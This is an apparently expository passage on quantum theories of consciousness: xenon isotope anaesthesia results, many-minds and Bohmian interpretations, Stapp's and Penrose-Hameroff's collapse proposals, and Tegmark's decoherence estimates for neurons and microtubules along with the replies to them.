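Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that hardly reacts with anything. Its isotopes have almost identical chemistry, but only some have nuclear spin. In 2018, Li and colleagues gave each of 80 mice one of four isotopes along with a low dose of isoflurane, and checked whether they could turn over when placed on their backs. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, report that half the mice lost this reflex at a concentration of 15 per cent for isotopes without spin and 22 per cent for isotopes with spin. The isotopes with spin were about a third less potent.

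Neven and colleagues suggest that a xenon nucleus with spin acts as an extra qubit, which allows larger superpositions to form and so counteracts the anaesthetic. They accept that the result needs replication because it used only 20 mice per isotope. They plan to repeat the comparison with fruit flies and with brain organoids, clumps of about 100,000 human neurons grown from stem cells. An isotope effect in organoids would show that nuclear spin changes electrical activity, but nobody knows whether organoids have experiences that an anaesthetic could remove.

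Some explanations of the mouse result do not identify experience with a quantum state. In *Could radical pairs play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia?*, Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and Simon (2020) propose that xenon's nuclear spin affects a chemical reaction between pairs of electrons. Wang and Ozturk object that there is no evidence for such pairs at the sites where anaesthetics bind.

Wang and Ozturk's own model relies on the handedness of biological molecules. Proteins and membranes can let electrons with one spin direction through more easily than those with the other, and they suggest that nuclear spin similarly affects how easily xenon reaches its target. This requires a nucleus to keep its spin direction for a while, but not long-range coherence. Spin could then change how well the drug works, as any other property that affects binding would. They also point out that xenon might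 compete with isoflurane for the same site on a receptor, which complicates an experiment that uses both gases.

The 2018 finding remains unsettled. In May 2026, Wang and Ozturk wrote that every interpretation of it, including theirs, depends on whether it can be reproduced. Equipment for fly experiments is becoming cheaper. *Validation of Hyperbaric Pressure System with Xenon Anesthesia for Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) demonstrates a simple syringe system for exposing flies to xenon at pressures below four atmospheres.

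### Whether classical computers could have unified experience

Pearce infers that ordinary digital computers have no unified experience, however intelligent their behaviour. He regards them, like rocks, as collections of tiny separate experiences, but he counts superfluid helium as a unified subject and thinks future quantum computers might qualify too. Neven and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about current AI systems, writing that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious".

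Both arguments need an explanation of why brains differ from chips. If the Schrödinger equation always holds, the electrons in a chip also form superpositions that quickly decohere. Pearce says these are irrelevant to the program the chip runs, but his critics say the same about superpositions in neurons. His distinction depends on the result of an experiment nobody has performed. Under Neven and colleagues' rule, superpositions in a chip should also produce experiences, though perhaps only simple and separate ones.

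Pearce's account has a similar difficulty with sleep. He writes that neurons behave classically during dreamless sleep, when unified experience disappears. But a sleeping brain is almost as warm as a waking one and contains the same water and ions, so there is no obvious reason for decoherence to be much faster. The difference would have to come from how the neurons are organised, which could also be used to explain the loss of experience in a classical theory.

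Neven and colleagues also argue that feelings would be useless to a machine whose behaviour was determined or random. Since pleasure usually accompanies behaviour that helps an organism survive, they suspect that organisms use quantum processes to choose. This argument resembles Georgiev's first theorem, and identity theorists can give the same reply to both.

### What decoherence does in each theory

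Suppose two resting neurons enter the state (|F⟩|F⟩ + |R⟩|R⟩)/√2, and the environment then records whether they are firing. Neven and colleagues hold that the experience occurs when the superposition forms. In their account, decoherence helps determine which alternatives can be experienced and prevents the different versions of the system from detecting one another. Pearce holds that the superposition itself is the experience and that decoherence ends it.

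D'Ariano and Faggin would count the two neurons as one possible mind while their joint state is pure. Once the pair becomes entangled with the environment, any mind that includes the pair would have to include the environment too. In their account, the entanglement that causes decoherence therefore determines what a mind must include. In Georgiev's theory, the environment's measurement produces a public record of whether the neurons fired, but this record doesn't reveal the mind. The record would be the same in all four theories.

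## Accounts that add minds, collapse or particles to decoherence

Zurek thinks decoherence is enough to explain why a surgeon who reads an electrode remembers either a spike or silence, because the surgeon is the set of records in one branch. Other physicists and philosophers accept the branches but think something more is needed to explain why the surgeon experiences only one of them. Some add a law connecting minds to the state vector, while others add a physical collapse or particles that always have definite positions.

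### Zeh's many minds

Zeh proposed a theory of this kind in *The Problem of Conscious Observation in Quantum Mechanical Description*, an essay he circulated in 1981 and later revised. He assumes that the Schrödinger equation always holds and that the state vector is a complete description. The universe's state vector then contains every outcome of every measurement. In Zeh's view, the observer's consciousness splits, while the world remains a single quantum state.

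A classical physicist could match each state of mind to a state of the brain. Zeh can't, because an entangled brain has no state vector of its own, so he matches states of mind to parts of the universe's state vector. Suppose that some small part of the nervous system is the physical carrier of the surgeon's consciousness. It is always possible to write the state vector of the universe as

Ψ = Σ cₙ|χₙ⟩|φₙ⟩,

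where the states χₙ of the carrier are orthogonal to one another, and so are the states φₙ of everything else. Within each term the carrier does have a state vector, and Zeh proposes that it corresponds to one conscious experience.

Like Zurek, Zeh uses decoherence to explain why memories look classical. He compares a memory to the handedness of a sugar molecule, which passing photons and molecules constantly record. Observers agree with one another because communication and shared causes correlate their memories.

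But decoherence does not determine which terms are experiences. It often happens where there is no observer, and even within one decohered branch most parts of a brain remain entangled with each other. Zeh therefore needs a finer division than branches provide, and he uses the formula to get it. This is risky because the states χₙ diagonalize the carrier's density matrix but need not be pointer states. If two of the coefficients cₙ have the same size, the formula does not even fix their states uniquely.

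The mismatch can be large. In *Does Decoherence Make Observations Classical?*, Page (2021) imagines a baseball whose velocity is uncertain by about 100 miles per hour. After 6.4 seconds in the air, its position is uncertain by about 288 metres. By then, collisions with air molecules have destroyed interference between positions even an atom's width apart. Yet most of the states that make the ball's density matrix exactly diagonal are still spread widely, typically over hundreds of metres. Zurek and the physicist Juan Pablo Paz had expected such states to coincide with pointer states after decoherence, but in this example they never do.

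Page does not conclude that anyone would see a smeared baseball. People see by intercepting photons, which record much narrower positions, and their eyes and neurons decohere too. Zeh takes the example to mean that decoherence cannot guarantee a classical-looking state for the carrier of consciousness. He accepts this because he requires only memory to look classical. He also admits that his link between mind and matter is still vaguely defined.

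### Minds that follow their own law

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer made the link explicit in 1988. They assume that certain brain states correspond to definite conscious states, and that these brain states form a preferred basis. A law about minds therefore sets the basis of experience, whatever the environment does. *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* describes the rest of the theory. Each brain has an infinite set of minds. When the surgeon's brain enters the state

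α|saw spike⟩ + β|saw silence⟩,

each mind moves at random to one of the two alternatives, with probabilities |α|² and |β|². The physical world stays deterministic, and chance applies only to minds. The theory is dualist, because a complete description of the physical world would not reveal which experience a particular mind has.

Albert and Loewer give each brain infinitely many minds because, if each had only one, a person could meet a version of someone else that has no mind. Suppose the surgeon and a colleague each measure one of two entangled spins, whose results always match. The surgeon's only mind goes to "up", and the colleague's, independently and by chance, goes to "down". When they compare notes, the surgeon meets a version of the colleague who reports "up" and has no mind. *Constraints on Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2009) calls such versions "mindless hulks" and gives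 avoiding them as one of the main reasons for the theory. The two minds could avoid the mismatch only by coordinating instantly at a distance. With infinitely many minds per brain, every version of the colleague has some, so no coordination is necessary.

*Constraints on Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* objects that infinite sets cannot account for probability, because even when silence is four times as likely as a spike, equal numbers of minds perceive each. The numbers are equal, but the objection is weak because infinite sets with equally many members can still differ in size. The interval from 0 to 0.8 contains as many points as the interval from 0.8 to 1 but is four times as long. Albert and Loewer also give each mind its own 80 per cent chance of perceiving silence, so they do not have to count minds.

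The philosopher Michael Lockwood developed another version in 1989 and 1996. According to *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015), he denies that the laws of physics prefer any basis. He holds that the brain has a "consciousness basis", in which each state corresponds to a maximal experience, everything a person is aware of at one time. In his view, the preferred basis and collapse are both illusions that come from how conscious minds relate to the physical world. *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* takes the same view of the basis but keeps the language of many worlds. It suggests using the basis that suits present-day sentient beings to describe worlds before there were any minds.

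Lockwood drops the individual minds that Albert and Loewer follow through time. In their theory, a surgeon about to look at the electrode can ask what this particular mind will see. In Lockwood's, the surgeon will have both experiences, and no further fact connects the surgeon's present experience to only one of the later ones. *Brain as quantum-like computer* reports an argument by the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett that the two theories are not equivalent, contrary to what Lockwood believed, because only Albert and Loewer's minds last long enough to have reliable memories of their own past states.

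Zeh praises Lockwood for recognising that decoherence is essential to many-minds accounts. Memory and agreement between people do depend on decoherence, but the law about minds could still use a different basis. If it used equal superpositions of |saw spike⟩ and |saw silence⟩, the surgeon's two possible experiences would be equally likely whatever the neuron did. The surgeon would still say "I saw a spike" in one branch and "I saw nothing" in the other, because speech depends on decohered records, so no one's reports would reveal the mismatch with experience. Albert and Loewer have to assume that experience agrees with what people report. Natural selection cannot explain this agreement, because the minds in their theory have no effect on the brain.

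The law also allows experiences to occur under unexpected conditions. *On the foundations of quantum theory* (2018) notes that in Albert and Loewer's theory, a person's present experience is compatible with the universe having always been in its vacuum state. A law of this kind requires only that the state vector have the right component, whether or not the usual history of bodies, senses and records lies behind it.

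An outside observer could not detect any of these minds. Since the physical state always follows the Schrödinger equation, brain recordings would be exactly those Zurek predicts.

### Page's law of perception

Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, gives the law a mathematical form. He assigns each possible perception k an "awareness operator" Aₖ, which unknown laws of nature fix once and for all. If ρ is the quantum state of the universe, the measure of the perception is

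Tr(Aₖρ),

the average value of Aₖ in that state. The measure says how much of the perception exists, and many perceptions exist at once.

On this view, perceptions could be classical without decoherence. Suppose perceptions depended directly on an isolated neuron in the state |+⟩, an equal superposition of firing, |F⟩, and resting, |R⟩. If the awareness operators test for |F⟩ and |R⟩, they give two definite perceptions, each with measure 1/2, although the environment holds no record of the neuron's state. If they test for |+⟩ and |−⟩, they give one perception with measure 1, of neither firing nor resting. Decoherence would change the measures of the |+⟩ and |−⟩ perceptions to 1/2 each, but the perceptions would be as strange as before. Page suggests operators that each respond to a narrow range of positions, but adds that the real ones would act on brain states, not on baseballs.

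It would be a remarkable coincidence if a fixed law happened to suit the observables that the environment records. Page (2021), in *Classicality of Consciousness in Quantum Darwinism*, offers a way to avoid it. He models part of the brain as N two-level systems. Decoherence has left them either all pointing along a direction n, such as the one for Z, or all pointing the opposite way. The law contains awareness operators for every direction, each of which tests whether all N systems point along its own. If the systems point along n, the operator for a direction at an angle θ from n has the measure

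[(1 + cos θ)/2]ᴺ.

For θ = 0 this is 1. For a direction at right angles, such as the one for X, it is 1/2 with one system and about 10⁻³⁰¹ with a thousand. Operators for the wrong directions therefore contribute almost nothing when there are many systems.

Suppose that a perception counts as classical if its direction is among the 1 per cent closest to n or its opposite. Page's formula then gives the share of the total measure that belongs to classical perceptions:

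| Copies in the brain | Classical share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 2,760 | all but about one part in a million |

A single system is just as decohered as a thousand, yet only 1 per cent of its measure is classical. The classical appearance in this model therefore depends mainly on redundancy, and the copies have to be in the brain. The model also assumes that each operator tests for the same direction in every system, and that operators close to n produce perceptions of definite objects. Page says he cannot predict how the content of a perception depends on its operator. Awareness operators do not affect how the quantum state changes, so an outside observer would again record nothing unusual.

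### Stapp's conscious choices

In the physicist Henry Stapp's theory, the mind affects the brain. Tegmark's calculations seemed to rule out any role for large-scale quantum effects in thought. Stapp replied in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his theory depends on decoherence and is not threatened by it.

Stapp starts with the release of chemical transmitters. Calcium ions enter a nerve terminal through channels about a nanometre wide and travel about 50 nanometres to the sites where they trigger release. Passing through such a narrow channel makes an ion's velocity uncertain by about one part in 300. By the end of the trip, its position is uncertain by about 0.17 nanometres, roughly the size of the ion. Stapp concludes that the brain enters a superposition of releasing and not releasing the transmitter. Collisions with water molecules would make the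 ion's arrival uncertain anyway, but his argument requires only that the brain have many possible patterns of activity.

Decoherence quickly turns these into a mixture of nearly classical patterns, all of which continue to exist as far as the Schrödinger equation is concerned. Stapp then adds collapse, following the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Eugene Wigner. Each possible experience E has an operator P that keeps the brain patterns compatible with E and removes the others. The brain's own activity determines which E has the greatest weight. The person may then consent to put a question to nature, namely whether E will occur. Nature answers yes or no with the usual quantum probabilities, and the brain's state collapses to match. Averaged over the two answers, the question changes the brain's density matrix ρ to

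PρP + (1 − P)ρ(1 − P).

A person controls behaviour by asking the same question repeatedly. This relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement holds a system in place. Suppose that a pattern representing an intention would, if left alone, turn completely into a different pattern over some period. When the Schrödinger equation drives such a change, the probability of finding the new pattern grows with the square of the time, so it is tiny at first. Each yes returns the brain to its starting point. With n equally spaced questions, the probability that every answer is yes is

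[cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ.

This probability is zero if a single question is asked at the end of the period, 78 per cent for ten questions and 98 per cent for a hundred. Stapp proposes that mental effort makes the questions more frequent and so keeps an intention in place. He compares this to William James's view that the will works by holding a difficult idea before the mind.

The main objection is that the environment already has the effect attributed to the questions. A question removes the off-diagonal entries that connect patterns compatible with E to the rest. In Stapp's own account, decoherence has already removed the interference between different patterns, so those entries are zero and the question leaves the density matrix unchanged. Stapp answers that the Zeno effect works on mixtures as well as on state vectors. This is correct for an isolated mixture, but a brain's surroundings monitor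 it continuously. If they measured the pattern 10,000 times during the period, it would survive with a probability of 99.98 per cent, and ten conscious questions would make no noticeable difference.

People's thoughts change despite this monitoring by the environment. The changes must therefore be ones that frequent checking does not prevent, such as the breakdown of a pattern at a constant rate k. The pattern's chance of surviving for a time t is e⁻ᵏᵗ. Checking the pattern n times at equal intervals over that period gives (e⁻ᵏᵗᐟⁿ)ⁿ, which is the same number. Stapp would have to find a brain process that conscious questions can hold in place even though the environment's monitoring does not.

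Stapp also concedes that no known law governs the choice to consent, and he leaves how people make that choice to future research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that nobody has worked out precisely how superpositions and collapses occur in the neural activity that accompanies experience.

Unlike the many-minds theories, Stapp's theory predicts a difference that an outside observer could record. Someone making an effort should sustain a pattern of brain activity for longer than a classical statistical model of the same brain would allow. Stapp finds support in psychological experiments on attention, which suggest that people perceive many things in parallel but select actions one at a time, though he does not claim that these results rule out a classical explanation. In a 2015 version of the theory, he proposed that the observer's values bias nature's answers. This would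 be a larger departure from standard quantum mechanics, because outcomes in the brain would no longer follow the Born rule.

### Penrose and Hameroff's moments of collapse

Penrose also believes that collapse is real, but he rejects the idea that observers cause it. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) recounts his example of a distant, lifeless planet whose weather is in a superposition because it depends on microscopic events. A spacecraft photographs the planet and sends the picture to Earth. If conscious observation causes collapse, the planet acquires definite weather only when someone looks at the picture. In Stapp's theory, collapse acts directly on the brain, but the brain is entangled with the picture and the picture with the planet, so the theory has the same consequence.

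Penrose proposes that gravity causes collapse, with or without an observer. When an object is in a superposition of two places, the two alternatives have different gravitational fields, and he argues that such a superposition is unstable. He estimates its lifetime as

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Superpositions of single electrons could last almost indefinitely, while those of large objects would disappear at once. For a collapse to occur after a fortieth of a second, E_G would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

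Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Hameroff suggest that each such collapse in the appropriate part of the brain is an elementary act of consciousness. They locate these collapses in microtubules, which are built from the protein tubulin. In their theory, tubulin molecules in many neurons enter a joint superposition and then collapse together. This collapse produces the experience, whereas in Stapp's theory collapse puts the brain into a state that matches an experience.

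Decoherence threatens Penrose and Hameroff's proposal because the superposition has to last until gravity ends it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they chose microtubules partly because they need a place where the warm, wet surroundings do not act on the superposition first. If those surroundings recorded the arrangement of the tubulin earlier, nearby water and ions would become part of the superposition. Their masses would contribute to E_G, and any later collapse would depend on movements in the surroundings as well as in the microtubules. In this theory, decoherence alone would produce no moment of experience, so the proposal depends on how long microtubules can keep their quantum states.

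Penrose has a separate reason for wanting new physics. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that mathematical insight involves steps no computer could carry out. A computer can simulate a random process, so he suggests that the outcome of gravitational collapse is neither random nor computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes his ideas on how this could happen as sketches that are far from complete. Allori and Bricmont add that even a successful theory of this kind would not explain why a collapse feels like anything, since quantum mechanics describes only the objective side.

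Experimenters could test the physical half of the proposal without a brain. A heavy enough object should stop showing interference after a time τ, however well it is shielded from its environment, whereas the many-minds theories predict that the interference would continue. But a collapse in a microtubule would leave the tubulin in a definite arrangement, and a recording made afterwards would look the same as one from a microtubule that had undergone ordinary decoherence.

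### Particles that occupy one branch

Louis de Broglie in the 1920s and David Bohm in 1952 developed a theory that has neither collapse nor multiple minds. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, also called Bohmian mechanics, matter consists of particles that have definite positions at all times. The state vector, written as a function Ψ of the positions of all the particles, is called the wave function. It always follows the Schrödinger equation and also determines how the particles move. The velocity of particle k is

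(ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ),

where mₖ is its mass, ∇ₖΨ is the rate at which Ψ changes as the particle's position changes, and Im means the imaginary part. Every quantity in the formula takes its value at the actual positions of all the particles.

After the electrode interacts with the neuron, the wave function has two packets, one for a click and one for silence. A click and silence involve different arrangements of the electrode's particles, so the packets barely overlap. The actual particles are in only one of them. Suppose it is the click packet. The silent packet is then almost zero at the particles' positions, so it drops out of the formula and the click packet alone guides their motion. If the particles' initial positions follow the distribution |Ψ|², their later positions do too, and a click occurs with probability |α|².

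A surgeon who looks at the electrode will see what it shows. In *Position Measurements and the Empirical Status of Particles in Bohmian Mechanics*, Lazarovici (2019) calculates that the probability of a pointer being on the left while a camera records it on the right is practically zero. The pointer's particles determine which packet guides the camera's particles, and the same applies to the particles in a brain. Decoherence keeps this arrangement stable because, once air molecules and photons have also moved to different places in the two packets, the empty packet has almost no chance of meeting the occupied one again and influencing the particles.

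In *Impossible Pilot Wave*, Bell first describes the packets for the different results of a measurement moving apart, and only then adds a particle to the wave function. The packets without the particle continue to exist, so the particle explains the surgeon's single experience only if experience depends on where the particles are. Bell accepted this, and held that the theory constructs what people observe from the positions of the particles. *Neural Unpredictability, the Interpretation of Quantum Theory, and the Mind-Body Problem* cites him for the view that people are aware of the positions of some particles in their brains, but objects that nobody has specified which particles these are or how the set changes as the brain changes.

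Brown and Wallace (2005), in *Solving the measurement problem*, argue that Bell's requirement is unjustified. They consider a measurement whose result is certain, so that only one packet exists at the end. Most physicists would say that this packet accounts for the result without particles. When the result is uncertain, each packet looks just like one that would have been enough by itself. The packets without particles still have the structure of cats and people, so particles in one packet can't prevent the others from containing observers. Brown and Wallace quote Deutsch, who called such theories "parallel-universe theories in a state of chronic denial".

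Lazarovici replies that in this theory the wave function determines how matter moves but does not represent matter. A brain consists of particles moving relative to one another in ordinary space, whereas packets are patterns in an abstract space with three dimensions for every particle. He adds that the universe's wave function might never change, in which case all the activity in brains would belong to the particles. Brown and Wallace regard that possibility as speculative, and argue that the wave function deserves to count as real because it is so complex and affects how particles move.

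Both sides can accept the same equations, so the dispute is about whether a pattern in the wave function could have experiences. Someone who thinks that any structure with the right organisation has a mind will conclude that the empty packets have minds, and the particles then don't explain why there is only one experience. Lazarovici avoids this conclusion by denying that the packets are organised like a brain. *The Reality in Bohmian Quantum Mechanics* simply postulates that mental states depend on the particles alone. It also answers the objection that positions at a single instant contain too little information for a mind, by letting experience depend on the particles' paths over time.

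This dependence on position matters for some of the quantum-state accounts. If two experiences differed only in the spins of atomic nuclei, they could correspond to orthogonal states with no difference in particle positions. The particles' positions would not determine which experience occurred until some further process moved the particles to different places for each experience. Nerve impulses easily produce such a difference because they move ions.

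Bohmian mechanics makes the same laboratory predictions as textbook quantum mechanics, which Allori and Bricmont take as proof that quantum mechanics does not need consciousness to produce collapse. An outside observer cannot use the particles to learn more than the Born rule allows, because the observer's records are made of particles that follow the same distribution. A person could not learn more by examining their own experience either. Page (1995), in *Attaching Theories of Consciousness to Bohmian Quantum Mechanics*, compares versions of the theory in which perceptions depend on the particles' path, on the wave function, or on both. He concludes that no single perceiver could test for certain whether perceptions in other branches exist, because people are directly aware only of their own perceptions.

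### Interference with an observer

Zeh suggests an experiment that would separate some of these theories, at least in principle. Physicists have observed interference with large molecules, and Zeh asks what would happen if a conscious observer went through such an experiment while aware of which path they were taking. The two-level neuron gives a simple version. Let an isolated observer look at a neuron that began in |+⟩, so that their joint state is

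(|F⟩|saw spike⟩ + |R⟩|saw silence⟩)/√2.

A second experimenter then measures whether the pair is in exactly this state. If no collapse has occurred, the answer is yes every time. If the observer's experience has collapsed the state, the pair is in either |F⟩|saw spike⟩ or |R⟩|saw silence⟩, each of which gives yes only half the time. The experimenter would need to control every particle that held a trace of what the observer saw, which for a human brain is far beyond any foreseeable technology.

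Stapp's theory predicts half if the observer had a conscious experience, and Penrose's predicts half if the superposition lasted longer than τ. Replacing the observer with an unconscious object of the same mass would distinguish the two theories, because only Penrose's would still predict a collapse.

Zurek, Page, the many-minds theorists and the supporters of de Broglie–Bohm theory all predict that the answer will be yes every time. Zeh thinks this result would make many minds hard to avoid, since both alternatives must have existed to interfere. The result would show that both parts of the quantum state affected the outcome. But in de Broglie–Bohm theory an empty packet can interfere with an occupied one, so the result wouldn't show whether anyone had experienced the other alternative.

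## How long quantum states last in neural tissue

Some accounts of the mind require quantum states in the brain to last for a minimum time. For example, Penrose and Hameroff's account requires superpositions in microtubules to survive until gravity makes them collapse, and D'Ariano and Faggin's requires a pure state to hold an experience for about a second. How long such states can last depends on the charges, distances and temperature in neural tissue. Most later work either relies on or disputes the estimates in Tegmark's 1999 paper.

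### Tegmark's estimate for a firing neuron

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When the neuron fires, sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 30 millivolts positive. Tegmark works out how many ions this takes by treating the membrane as a capacitor:

N = πdLf ε₀(U₁ − U₀)/(qh).

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the axon, f is the fraction of its surface without insulating myelin, h is the membrane thickness, U₁ − U₀ is the voltage change, q is the charge of one ion, and ε₀ is the electric constant. An axon 10 micrometres wide and 10 centimetres long, with a thousandth of its surface bare and a membrane 8 nanometres thick, takes in about two million ions. Tegmark rounds this to a million.

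A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have about a million ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell, with the two positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. Anything that responds to where an ion is will be affected differently by the two positions. Tegmark considers collisions with water molecules, collisions with other ions, and the electrical forces on ions farther away.

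A particle that bounces off an ion carries away information about the ion's position, accurate to about the particle's own wavelength. At body temperature, 310 K, the wavelength of a water molecule or a sodium ion is about 0.03 nanometres. This is some 300 times smaller than the distance across the membrane, so a single collision is enough to show which side the ion is on. The interference for one ion falls as e^(−Λt), where Λ is the number of collisions per second. For N ions, one collision with any of them is enough, and the decoherence time is

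τ = 1/(NΛ).

An ion in water collides strongly with a water molecule about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so the decoherence time τ for a million ions is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Collisions with other ions give a similar figure. Only about one particle in 5,000 is an ion, but ions deflect one another from much farther away than water molecules deflect them.

An ion that never collides with the sodium ions still feels their electrical force, which differs slightly depending on which side of the membrane they are on. The difference is roughly Ngq²s/a³, where s is the distance between the two alternatives, a is the distance to the ion and g is Coulomb's constant. The ion holds a record once this difference has changed its momentum by more than the spread its momentum already had, which is about √(mk_BT) for an ion of mass m. This takes

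τ = a³√(mk_BT)/(Ngq²s),

or about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for an ion a few nanometres away.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a different size of axon would change them by a few powers of ten. Tegmark leaves out screening, in which the matter between charges weakens the electrical forces between them. Including it would lengthen the decoherence times for interactions between ions. But water molecules do much of the screening, and their collisions alone give a decoherence time of 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark finds that the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds even if a neuron could fire by moving a single ion.

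The figure of 10⁻²⁰ seconds is too short to take literally, because a molecular collision itself lasts much longer. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, considers surroundings whose pushes stay correlated for a memory time τ_c. Interference then falls slowly at first, and the decoherence time is about

√(τ_Tτ_c),

where τ_T is the time without memory. For water, Dewan puts τ_c at 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, which raises the neuron's decoherence time from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. Dewan states that the formula reduces to Tegmark's result when the memory vanishes, but in that limit it gives zero. It applies only when τ_c is longer than τ_T, as it is here. The corrected time is still a hundred trillion times shorter than a spike.

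*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) objects to measuring quantum lifetimes in seconds because interference shrinks by a constant factor in each interval and never reaches exactly zero, so any cutoff depends on how much remaining interference one chooses to ignore. The paper proposes counting rounds of interaction with the environment instead. The objection is fair for borderline cases, but a neuron is not one. For a single ion with a decoherence time of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, a one-millisecond spike lasts 10¹¹ decoherence times, which reduces the interference to e^(−10¹¹) of its initial value.

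### The same calculation for microtubules

A microtubule is a hollow tube 24 nanometres across, made of 13 parallel filaments. Each filament is a string of tubulin dimers, pairs of protein units that can switch between two shapes with different electric dipole moments. In one model, a boundary between dimers pointing in opposite directions, called a kink, travels along the tube. Tegmark asks how long a kink could remain in a superposition of two places.

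The model has 18 calcium ions on each filament, which gives the kink an effective charge of about 940 electron charges. Tegmark assumes the kink's two positions are at least a tube's diameter apart and the nearest outside ion is about 26 nanometres away. The formula for distant ions then gives a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He leaves out collisions with water because supporters of quantum computation in microtubules had argued that the nearby water is ordered and part of the quantum system.

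A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, five million times longer than its superposition would last. Across both calculations, Tegmark's decoherence times range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural processes take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer.

Dewan argues that the question is still open for microtubules because their surroundings may have a longer memory than water. However, Tegmark's formula for distant ions does not assume that the surroundings lack memory. In his derivation, interference falls as e^(−t²/2τ²), which already includes the slow start that Dewan wants to add. Even if the correction did apply, lengthening the decoherence time from 10⁻¹³ seconds to a millisecond would require surroundings with a memory of about four months.

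### The reply from Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński

The best-known reply is *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński. They agree that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely and say that no current quantum theory of the brain uses them. Their objections concern microtubules, where they think Tegmark analysed the wrong superposition. Penrose and Hameroff's theory involves a tubulin dimer in two shapes at once, rather than a kink in two places.

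Penrose and Hameroff calculated that the gravitational energy of such a superposition comes mostly from atomic nuclei displaced by about their own width, a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). Tegmark used a distance of 24 nanometres between the alternatives, about ten million times larger. Decoherence time is inversely proportional to this distance, so using the smaller distance makes it about ten million times longer.

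Hagan and colleagues also reject Tegmark's treatment of the kink as a large net charge. Tubulin carries many other charges, and ions in the surrounding fluid gather around them and cancel most of their effect within about a nanometre. They therefore describe tubulin by its electric dipole moment p, which gives

τ = εa⁴√(mk_BT)/(3gqps),

apart from a factor that depends on angles. The constant ε measures how much the surrounding medium weakens electrical forces. They set it at 10, which they consider conservative because its value for water can reach 80. They place the nearest ion 14 nanometres from the centre of the tube and obtain 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

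To reach the times that Penrose and Hameroff need, they add protection from the surroundings. Layers of ordered water cover a microtubule, and the protein actin can form a gel around it. They suggest that a bundle of microtubules inside such a gel would have no disruptive ions within hundreds of nanometres, which would extend the decoherence time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would later turn to liquid and let the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell.

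### Problems with the longer estimates

Most of the increase comes from the femtometre separation. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, put Tegmark's separation back into the dipole formula and got only 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The femtometre separation is hard to justify because ions and water respond to how far tubulin's charges move, regardless of which distance matters most for gravity. Hagan and colleagues cite an estimate that a change of shape moves a tubulin unit by about a tenth of its radius, or some 0.2 nanometres. With that distance and their other values, their formula gives about 5 nanoseconds.

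The decoherence time also depends on the number of tubulins. Hagan and colleagues use the dipole of a single dimer, but their theory requires about a billion tubulins, spread over roughly a thousand neurons, for collapse to occur after half a second. If all of them belong to one superposition and each affects its own nearby ions, the remaining interference is the product of a billion factors. With Tegmark's time dependence, this divides the decoherence time by the square root of a billion, reducing it from 10⁻⁴ seconds to about 3 nanoseconds.

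Screening also helps less than the formula suggests. Water weakens the force on a distant ion because the water molecules near the protein turn in response to its charge. If they turn differently for the two shapes, their orientation carries information about the shape, which itself causes decoherence. Tegmark makes a similar point about his own calculation, noting that the particles closest to the system dominate decoherence and also screen the system from the rest. Ordered water would avoid this only if it responded to both shapes in the same way.

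Hagan and colleagues compare the cell's energy supply to the power that keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. But a laser beam is close to a coherent state, the most classical kind of state by Zurek's sieve. The power keeps the beam's amplitude and phase steady, but it would not stop a superposition of two different beams from decohering quickly as light escaped. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that error correction could follow helical paths around the microtubule, but they identify no process that would detect and reverse an error.

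Their more interesting objection concerns temperature. In Tegmark's formula, decoherence takes longer as the temperature rises and happens instantly at absolute zero, the opposite of what laboratories find. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) repeats this objection. The odd behaviour comes from Tegmark's simplifying assumption that each outside ion is as precisely located as its thermal momentum allows, which he made because it gives the slowest decoherence. Near absolute zero, this assumption makes the ion's position so uncertain that the formula no longer applies. Rosa and Faber derive a different formula for that case, in which decoherence slows as the temperature falls. With Tegmark's distances, the switch between formulas occurs less than a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, so the objection has little relevance to a brain at 310 K.

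Rosa and Faber only partly agree with Tegmark. They conclude that gravitational collapse in microtubules is incompatible with decoherence, but suggest that decoherence itself could produce consciousness once a protected superposition grows too large. Their models give decoherence times of 10⁻⁹ seconds when microtubules interact with ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for dipoles, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* calculates that thermal photons alone would take about a million seconds to decohere a tubulin dimer in a superposition of two places 8 nanometres apart. The threat therefore comes from ions and water, and shielding the superposition from heat radiation would not help.

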